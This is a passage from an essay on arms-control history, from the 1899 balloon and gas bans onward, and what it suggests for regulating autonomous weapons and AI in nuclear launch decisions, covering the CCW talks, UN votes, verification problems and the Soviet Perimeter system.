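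The declaration did not apply in the First World War either. Britain and Belgium had ratified it, but Germany had not. Under the official English text, in the UK government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), it stopped binding anyone in a war once a state outside the agreement joined in. Such clauses mean that a state doesn't have to hold back when its enemy won't, but they also allow one important holdout to release every other state from the agreement.

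That left Article 25. German aircraft bombed Antwerp in the first month of the war and Paris on August 30, 1914. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the drafters had not foreseen how weak defenses against bombers would be. A town with a garrison counted as defended, even though its soldiers could do almost nothing against a bomber. Most of the French towns Germany bombed held troops or military supplies, so it was hard to call them undefended, but most of the casualties were civilians.

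Royse's figures show how quickly bombing grew. England suffered 51 airship raids and 52 airplane raids, which killed 1,413 people. Allied aircraft made eight raids on German towns in 1914 and 305 in 1918, and only the armistice stopped a much larger campaign planned for the following spring.

Bombing paused because of shortages and losses. Germany sent no airships against England in 1914 because it had too few, and it suspended the raids after the summer of 1916 because British defenses were destroying too many of them. The older idea that civilians should be safe from attack survived mainly in complaints. In 1915 the British Home Office protested that German raids were killing women, children and small shopkeepers, and that civilized armies had until then spared such people. The Pope protested against the bombing of undefended Italian towns.

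Crozier was right that aircraft would become steerable, but he was wrong to expect that this would make bombing precise, because he had not considered how the enemy would respond. Guns and searchlights drove the German airships up from 3,000 feet to 9,000, and a later model flew at 18,500. The airships usually came at night, when crews could barely make out a city, let alone a particular building.

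### Why the ban failed

The ban looked sound in 1899 when judged by the four conditions. A breach would have been obvious, because the side being bombed would have known. Balloons had almost no value as bombers, few states were close to building anything better, and there was no air transport industry to object. The Seabed Treaty also banned a weapon that nobody had much use for at the time, and it has lasted.

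After the seabed ban was signed, missile submarines remained a better choice than launchers on the seabed, so the banned weapon's military value stayed low. Aircraft, by contrast, went from drifting balloons to airships with half a ton of bombs in eight years. Military value therefore has to stay low for as long as a ban is meant to last, not just on the day of signing. Whether it will is one side of the timing problem, and is harder to judge for a technology that is improving quickly than for a remote place.

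In 1907 no army had ever bombed an enemy from an airship, but French trials in 1905 had shown that it was practicable, and that was enough to make governments want to keep the option. Even in the First World War, air raids on cities did little damage to military targets, though they frightened people and, according to a German general, made Britain keep much of its air force at home. A ban can fail because governments expect a weapon to be valuable, whether or not they are right.

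The time limit made the 1899 ban easier to abandon. It ended automatically, so its supporters needed a new agreement just when the weapon had become attractive. The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, so a government that dislikes it has to act openly to change it or leave. A permanent ban on bombing would probably not have survived 1914 either, but France and Germany would have had to renounce it publicly instead of simply not signing a new agreement. However, Britain, France and Romania opposed a permanent ban in 1899, so the likely alternative to a temporary ban was one without several major powers.

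Civilians made much of the progress in aviation. Count Zeppelin founded his own company in 1898 after the German government refused to pay for his airship. The French war ministry stopped funding the inventor Clément Ader after his attempted flight in 1897. Governments could ignore flying machines for years and still end up with them, because private inventors and enthusiasts kept working. Flying clubs also trained people, and in 1907 an American consul reported that French clubs were preparing young working men for the army's balloon corps.

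Neither the 1899 ban nor the 1907 version restricted any of this. According to Lamberth and Scharre, none of the arms agreements of that period tried to stop the spread of the underlying science and technology. That would have been hard, since governments would have had to restrict flight itself to prevent bombing. In Antarctica, by contrast, the permitted activity was scientific research, and decades of it did not bring any country much closer to wanting a missile base there.

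The 1907 declaration is still in force. It was supposed to end with the third peace conference, which never met, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Ethiopia joined the declaration in August 1935. Two months later Italy, which was not a party, invaded Ethiopia and bombed it from the air.

### The gas declaration

The 1899 ban on gas shells failed for a different reason, which was its weak definition of what it prohibited. It had no time limit, and Germany and France were both parties to it in 1914.

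Captain Scheine of Russia first wanted to ban new explosives in general. When that failed, he proposed banning projectiles that spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. An Austro-Hungarian delegate pointed out that all explosives give off some harmful gas, so Scheine limited the ban to shells made to spread it. The ICRC text therefore covers only projectiles "the only object of which" is to spread such gases. The delegates were trying to distinguish gas shells from ordinary ones, which this wording did, and were not considering gas released without a shell.

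The ban covered only gas fired in artillery shells, so the canisters that Germany used at Ypres fell outside it. Yet the delegates in 1899 had objected to poisoning people, not just to shells. Poortugael had spoken of gas dropped from balloons, and supporters of the ban compared using gas to poisoning drinking water.

The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, cast the only vote against the gas ban in the subcommission. He said nobody had yet developed a practical gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would be crueler than other weapons. He also thought it illogical to forbid gas while allowing a torpedo to drown four or five hundred sailors at night. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not convinced, and noted in his diary that gas could kill many civilians in towns, whereas torpedoes were used only against armed forces.

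Mahan was right that the delegates were voting without evidence, and the problem with the definition partly supports him, since they could not describe a weapon they had never seen. But waiting for evidence would have meant waiting until armies had the weapon. Better wording probably would not have prevented the attack at Ypres, because both sides later also fired gas in shells, including kinds that the declaration plainly prohibited.

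The balloon declaration had avoided this mistake because its reference to "other new methods of a similar nature" was broad enough to include airships and airplanes, neither of which had yet been used to bomb anyone. But governments accepted it because balloons were useless as bombers in 1899, and they set the time limit accordingly. A ban based on a technology's current form can therefore fail in two ways when the technology changes. The new form may fall outside the definition, or it may be so useful that states no longer want the ban. Careful drafting can help with the first problem but not the second, and even the first is difficult when nobody has built the thing to be banned, as with superintelligence.

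## Autonomous weapons and other military AI

In 1907 the leading air powers refused to renew the ban on bombing, although nobody had yet bombed an enemy from an airship. Talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, are taking place when armed forces already use AI to pick out targets, steer drones and sort intelligence. A few of the weapons that campaigners hoped to ban in advance have reached the battlefield.

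### What armed forces already use

Most military AI advises people rather than firing weapons. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports and marks possible targets for officers to check. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes similar products that automatically assign tasks to drones and suggest to soldiers how to carry out an attack.

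Israel has used such tools on a large scale in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. On either account, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender, because a person approves each strike.

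Drones come closer to what such a treaty would cover. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target on a screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way without the link. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. A person still picks the target, so a drone with such a kit is not strictly an autonomous weapon. But Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, using a small computer that anyone can buy.

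Reports differ on how common autonomous weapons are. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of them, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but have not been widely deployed. The activists' account is probably more accurate, because campaigners would have good reason to report wide use if they saw it. Deen may be counting drones in general, most of which still have pilots.

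Language models have also entered military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same year, the Chinese state arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that runs on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. Officers would presumably not let a model make such decisions by itself, so the result is more useful as a warning about the models' advice.

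For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them separately. China's official defense budget, about $250 billion in 2025, does not show how much goes to AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021, from purchasing records, that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and covers different things from the American figure, so the two cannot show which country spends more, but they do show that both governments expect military AI to be worth paying for.

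### The campaign and the votes

Human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. It has grown to more than 250 organizations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found it.

Some autonomous weapons already existed by 2013. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, and many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. As in the Arctic, a ban on the whole class would have come too late to be pre-emptive. But the campaigners worried most about machines that would hunt people, and those mostly hadn't been built yet.

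Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the protocol on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In November 2023 the members agreed to meet for up to 20 days over the next two years to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind. A month earlier, as Stop Killer Robots noted, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

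Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists India and Russia among the five opponents. In December 2024, the Assembly created a new forum for discussing the weapons, with what Human Rights Watch (2024) called record support. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes the following year's text, which called for the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations." The full Assembly adopted it in December, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First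 Committee*.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The vote totals barely changed, but the United States, which supported the resolution in 2023, voted against it in December 2025, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It also went from supporting to opposing a broader resolution on military AI. That resolution only arranged for governments to exchange views, but American delegates said it risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Pentagon's policy, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate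 levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. India voted no in 2023, arguing that the CCW was the right forum and a treaty was premature, but it neither opposed nor abstained in December 2025.

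China abstained in both years. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, without human control at any stage, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to change their behavior by learning. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the proposal would resemble the Seabed Treaty in banning weapons that hardly any military would want, because they could not be switched off.

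The states that want a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argue that the laws of war did not anticipate machines choosing targets. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners count 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules. As at The Hague in 1907, the majority is large but includes few of the countries that lead in the weapon at issue.

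### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW held its review conference in Geneva in the third week of November 2026, a few weeks before Guterres's deadline. The prospects beforehand looked poor. Its expert group had agreed on a text in September, but The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

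The seven leading states proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches news reports. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, every important term in the proposal had alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate." A new draft on Friday proposed a "framework protocol," a term hardly anyone could explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions," though no longer necessarily a binding one. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

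The conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. It is hard to agree with Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, that this was a significant step forward. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it too left the instrument's nature unspecified. The United States and Russia can each still veto the result.

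Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must negotiate it outside the CCW. Governments did this with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after failing to get them inside it. Such a treaty could come quickly and might put some pressure on countries that stay out. But it would have the weakness Crootof identified, because the states that build the weapons would not be members.

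### Why autonomy is hard to see

Even if the major powers wanted a ban, they would struggle to verify compliance. Inspectors can see a drone's camera and engine, but not the software that interprets the images. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may therefore look like a "dumb" one. A drone that needs its pilot's approval to attack may differ from one that doesn't by a few lines of code.

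Inspectors solved a similar problem under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked identical to the SS-25 from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted, according to Fujimoto and Benz. A warhead's owner cannot stop it from emitting neutrons, but no comparable physical signal reveals which targets a program will attack.

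Inspectors could ask to see the software. Much of it would be a neural network, a very large set of numbers that the developers produced by training and cannot simply read. Researchers are working on ways to make such networks understandable to people, but according to Fujimoto and Benz these methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors could instead show the program thousands of pictures and record which ones made it attack. But that would also teach them what camouflage would fool it, so transparency would again conflict with security. Lamberth and Scharre hope that new techniques will eventually let inspectors confirm how a program behaves without learning anything else about it.

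A state could also change the program after the inspectors leave. A software update can reach every drone in an army overnight, while building a forbidden missile takes months and a factory. Lamberth and Scharre suggest installing devices that continuously monitor the software and report any change. But they warn that if an army updated its weapons for innocent reasons on the eve of a war, it might set off an alarm and convince its enemy that it was cheating.

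In the earlier invented example using Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a deal needed a detection rate of about 63 percent when a cheater had a 20 percent chance of arming successfully in each period. If that chance rises to 30 percent, no detection rate is high enough, because the expected profit from cheating (0.3 × 40 − 1 = 11) is more than everything the cheater can lose (10). A software update succeeds almost every time. If success is certain, the deal holds only if the advantage from cheating, *G*, is 11 or less, compared with 40 in the example. Even that limit is too hopeful, because the model assumes that the other side notices once a state has armed, and nobody may notice an update. A ban on a capability that a state can install overnight would therefore work mainly when the capability adds little military value.

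### Three remedies, tried on small drones

Lamberth and Scharre propose avoiding the problem by regulating something other than the software. Small armed drones are a hard test of their ideas because they are cheap, numerous and easy to convert from civilian models.

One option is to limit physical features that outsiders can see and states can't easily change, such as size, range or payload. In Lamberth and Scharre's example, states that fear swarms hunting people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because nobody could easily check what a missile carried.

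Banning piloted drones as well as autonomous ones makes the rule clear but much harder to obey. To prevent the use of autonomous drones, which neither uses widely, Russia and Ukraine would have to give up the piloted ones on which both now depend. The rule would also be hard to check. Soldiers can tie a grenade to a shop-bought quadcopter in minutes, so a violation may not be visible until someone uses the drone as a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone" for reasons like these.

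Another option is to regulate a weapon's behavior rather than its software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous warships should act near other vessels, including how they should signal before using force. Such rules are promising at sea, where crews can watch a ship approach and record what it does. With a small drone, observers usually see only the explosion, so they could not check whether a pilot had approved the attack, even if a rule required approval for every attack on a person. A drone that keeps coming after its radio link fails might be choosing its own target or using terminal guidance to reach one its pilot had already chosen. Rules about where drones may attack would be easier to check, but they would resemble the 1907 rule on undefended towns. Lamberth and Scharre find that attempts to confine a weapon to military targets have fared badly in wartime.

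The remaining option is to control hardware. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, which governments may be able to track. Running a trained model takes far fewer, and the V2U apparently uses one small commercial computer. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, which would be a roughly 4,000-fold reduction over nine years. Controls on advanced chips are therefore unlikely to keep target recognition out of small drones.

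A manufacturer could also use hardware to prevent software updates from changing the permitted program, either by storing it in memory that cannot be rewritten or by building it into a special chip. Inspectors could then check the chip instead of continually monitoring the software. This might be practical for a few dozen uncrewed warships, but Ukraine builds small drones by the million, and soldiers can replace a circuit board using simple tools.

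### A ban on weapons that target people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a narrower ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable to control, and restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants a similar prohibition and complained that the Geneva decision would delay it.

The main argument for treating people differently from equipment in rules on autonomous weapons is that software would find it harder to recognize which people are lawful targets. A tank or a military radar is a legitimate target almost regardless of what its crew is doing, but a person with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Software would have to judge conduct and intentions, often from a few seconds of poor video. There is also a moral objection to letting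 a machine decide to kill a human being, even if it makes no mistakes. And a ban covering only weapons that target people would let armies keep the Harpy and automatic missile defenses, which they would refuse to give up.

The 1997 treaty on landmines makes the same distinction. It bans mines that a person sets off and permits those designed for vehicles. An anti-personnel mine is in effect a very crude autonomous weapon, and most countries have given it up. But the treaty is losing members where the military value of mines has risen. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave because they thought they might need the mines.

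Soldiers have good reasons to object to the narrower ban as well. Most drones in Ukraine are used against infantry or lightly protected vehicles, and by most estimates drones now cause the majority of casualties there. An army short of soldiers would like one operator to manage many drones at once, which is hard if the operator must approve every attack. An army that obeyed the ban while its enemy did not would lose people as a result. Attacks on people are also hard to separate from attacks on equipment in practice, because the same drone can do either after a change of software, and vehicles usually have people in them.

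American officials have also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths by being more precise than frightened or tired soldiers. Captain Crozier made much the same argument for steerable aircraft in 1899, but air defenses later proved him wrong. Jamming, decoys and camouflage could similarly spoil the precision of autonomous drones. Lamberth and Scharre add that a belief in superhuman precision, whether or not it is true, may make governments less willing to limit such weapons. The argument from precision is weak until someone demonstrates that precision against an enemy who is trying to interfere, and the argument from casualties and manpower is much stronger.

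### Which of the four conditions hold

Nearly every kind of evidence used to judge military value in the earlier cases indicates that autonomous weapons have substantial value. They have budgets and prototypes, and the leading powers have objected to binding rules. It is less clear how much an army gains by letting a drone choose its target as well as steer toward it. Terminal guidance already defeats much of the jamming while leaving the choice of target to a pilot. If that remains good enough, states could ban autonomous target selection without giving up much military advantage. But an army that wants to launch hundreds of drones at once will see a larger advantage in letting them choose their own targets.

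Violations would be harder to detect than in any of the successful cases. An inspector who found a nuclear mine on the seabed would have known it was forbidden, but one who examined an autonomous drone might not be able to tell that it was autonomous. The United States tolerated poor verification on the seabed because a breach would have mattered little, and no major power is likely to think that about drones.

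Many states can build autonomous weapons, and the number is growing. The 2025 UN resolution warned that autonomous weapons could spread to "non-State actors," and parts that anyone can buy make this plausible. Far fewer countries can build large systems, such as autonomous warships and combat aircraft. An agreement among those countries would be easier to negotiate and to check, though it would do little about the weapons that most worry campaigners.

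As on the seabed, the commercial interest that matters most is what firms earn from whatever is banned. Drone makers and contractors would lose orders under a ban, but most AI companies earn little from software that chooses whom to kill. Inspections could draw wider opposition. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A serious inspection system might have to examine those companies' code, and many of them would object even if they had never sold anything to an army.

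## AI in nuclear launch decisions

A rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons would cover much less than a ban on autonomous weapons. As far as outsiders know, no state lets a machine make that decision, and few people say they want this. States could adopt the rule without giving up any weapons. It therefore resembles the Seabed Treaty more than any other proposal on military AI. Most nuclear-armed states have already accepted the principle, but in separate statements with different wording, and no treaty contains it.

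### What the ban would cover

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects a country's leader to its nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars warn of an attack, officers assess the warning and prepare options, the leader chooses one, and communications networks carry the order to the crews. The ban would forbid any system that could order a launch no person had chosen. Armed forces could still use AI to look for missiles in radar data, route messages around damaged links or draw up war plans.

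The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a human "in the loop," who must select the target and authorize the attack, from a human "on the loop," who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. A general who had five minutes to stop a machine from launching missiles would be on the loop. A ban that allowed this would be nearly worthless, because the missiles would launch even if the general were dead or cut off.

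### What governments have promised

The Association's list shows how much the wording varies.

| Date | Government | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons ("human political control") |
| August 2022 | Britain, France, United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | The same actions, for decisions to start or end nuclear use |
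| November 2024 | United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
| 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgment playing "a decisive role" |

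Pakistan also supports the principle. The list contains no commitment from Israel or North Korea.

The British, French and American promise of August 2022 is broader than the statement Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Its word "informing" extends the requirement for human involvement to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. But the 2024 statement is the only one that two nuclear rivals have made together. In May 2024, the American official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to make such a promise, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, and China did so that November.

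In Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This covers the steps after the decision, which the Biden–Xi statement does not mention. But the policy is domestic, so China and Russia have no right to insist on it, and Congress can repeal it.

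Russia objects to phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The objection suits a government that wants few restrictions, but it is partly correct. As of July 2026, the Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty sponsor an expert dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

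### The UN vote of December 2025

Mexico brought the issue to the United Nations in 2025. The General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." It also invites them to tell others how they apply these policies, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security." In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate stressed that the text created no new mechanism or process.

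The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Several of these governments had thus refused to support a demand much like their own promises. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, complained in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI, and then repeated the three states' 2022 commitment. The governments may also have objected to the text's scope, since it calls for human control over whole command systems, including communications, and presents this as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The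 votes are therefore poor evidence that any of these states wants a machine to decide on a launch.

Some supporters also criticized the text. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear states, which rejected it anyway. Switzerland said the text did not address what human control involves for nuclear weapons in particular.

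The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

### The Trump–Xi talks of November 2026

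Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The most specific account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to the television channel CNBC on November 20, after returning from the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using "SI," for "super intelligence," which is the administration's term for AI. He described the agreement in three ways:

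- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. None mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation. All three are also weaker than the 2024 statement in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as is arguably true of an officer who only watches a machine and could stop it.

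Voice of America reported in November that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front* quoted China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." That is a general principle and sets no rule for military decisions. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

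The 2024 statement remains a better basis for a nuclear agreement than Bessent's account of what the two men said to each other. His account may be accurate, but the statement puts both governments on record with the same words about the same weapons. They may also have a forum for discussing definitions, since Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents.

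### Perimeter and the case for automation

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement would need few members. No company sells a machine that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and a ban would leave contractors free to sell AI for warning and communications. Two of the four conditions therefore hold. Military value is harder to judge, and the best evidence comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system.

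In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they ordered a reply. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, published in 2009, recounts that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system in which computers would detect an attack and order retaliation by themselves. They rejected it and built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Perimeter was meant to work as follows:

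1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
3. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

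Former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of how automatic the Perimeter launch system was. According to Hoffman, it determined who could make the launch decision, but people still made it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Perimeter shows that states sometimes want this kind of automation. A government that expects to be destroyed in a first strike has a use for a system that guarantees retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it also made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true. If Yarynich was right, some automation might be safer than making a leader decide within minutes.

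But the Soviet Union kept people in the system even when it greatly feared a first strike and had considered removing them. This was probably because a government that automates the decision gives up its greatest power and risks being destroyed because of a faulty sensor. It can also guarantee retaliation in other ways, by hiding missiles in submarines or by authorizing officers in advance to fire if the leadership is dead. These alternatives reduce the value of the automated launch systems a ban would forbid, just as submarines reduced the value of seabed launchers.

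Some people still see value in automating nuclear launch decisions. In 2019 the American defense scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving a president too little time, and that the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack and direct the response. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, strongly supported military AI except in nuclear command. A North Korean law of 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. That could mean standing orders to officers instead of a machine, but North Korea has more reason than most to automate because it has few weapons and its leaders fear assassination.

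### Why nobody can check

American officials doubted in 1969 they could detect a small breach of the seabed ban, but a missile on the seabed was at least an object a ship might find. A machine's authority to launch may depend on a few lines of code or a switch in a bunker, neither of which satellites can see.

States would find inspection of nuclear launch systems harder to accept than almost any other kind. To confirm that no launch order can reach the missiles without a person's approval, inspectors would have to learn every route an order can take. They would then know which links to cut or imitate in a war. This is an extreme case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

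Perimeter is evidence against relying on states to reveal such systems voluntarily, even though a machine that guarantees retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993, from Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer. If Yarynich's account is correct, the secrecy makes sense, because Perimeter was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders, and it could do that without the Americans knowing.

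### When a machine advises and a person decides

A leader could keep a promise that only humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and still do what a machine recommends. Suppose an AI system combines radar, satellite and intelligence data, reports that an attack is almost certainly under way, and recommends a response. The leader has a few minutes to decide and approves it. A human has made the decision, but has had little chance to question the assessment behind it.

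In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could doubt the system because he knew it was new and could compare its report with data from ground radars, which showed nothing. An officer who saw only one confident conclusion drawn from all the sources would have had less basis for doubting it.

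The UN resolution warned of such problems, including shorter response times and the tendency to trust automated results. The Arms Control Association adds that former military officials fear false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that advise leaders. But better software might have correctly identified the reflections in 1983. Switzerland told the UN committee that the resolution could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Nobody has evidence from a real nuclear crisis to show which effect would be larger.

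A ban on AI advice would meet fewer of the conditions. Faster and more accurate warning has military value, contractors can earn money from it, and ordinary data processing is hard to distinguish from AI. The three Western powers' promise on "informing" decisions is a compromise that requires people to take part but doesn't exclude AI. It would be more useful if it specified what those people must do, such as examining the original sensor data before a warning reaches the leader. Other countries could not verify compliance with this either, but countries could compare procedures and training without revealing how they transmit launch orders.

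### Can low military value replace verification?

For drones, an undetectable software update makes a ban very hard to sustain. If nobody ever discovers the cheating, the cheater loses nothing, and the left side of Coe and Vaynman's inequality falls to zero. With no discounting, the deal then holds only if *λG*, the expected gain from cheating, is no larger than *k*, the cost of trying. In the earlier invented example, *k* is 1, so if cheating is certain to succeed, *G* would have to fall from 40 to 1.

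A machine with authority to launch might meet even this test. The software may be cheap to write, but a state that uses it accepts a permanent risk of starting a nuclear war by accident. In the model, *k* is the cost of an attempt to arm, so including this risk stretches the definition somewhat. Still, a government that believes the risk outweighs the benefit will keep people in charge even if nobody monitors it. In this sense, low military value can replace verification, as it did on the seabed.

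The seabed comparison also fails on the harm a breach could do. A small breach of the seabed ban would have mattered little to either side. A machine with launch authority might also gain its owner little, but a single false alarm could lead it to launch and kill millions of people in other countries. Those countries therefore have reason to worry about a breach even when nobody has a good reason to commit one. They have to trust a rival to judge the risks sensibly, including in a crisis.

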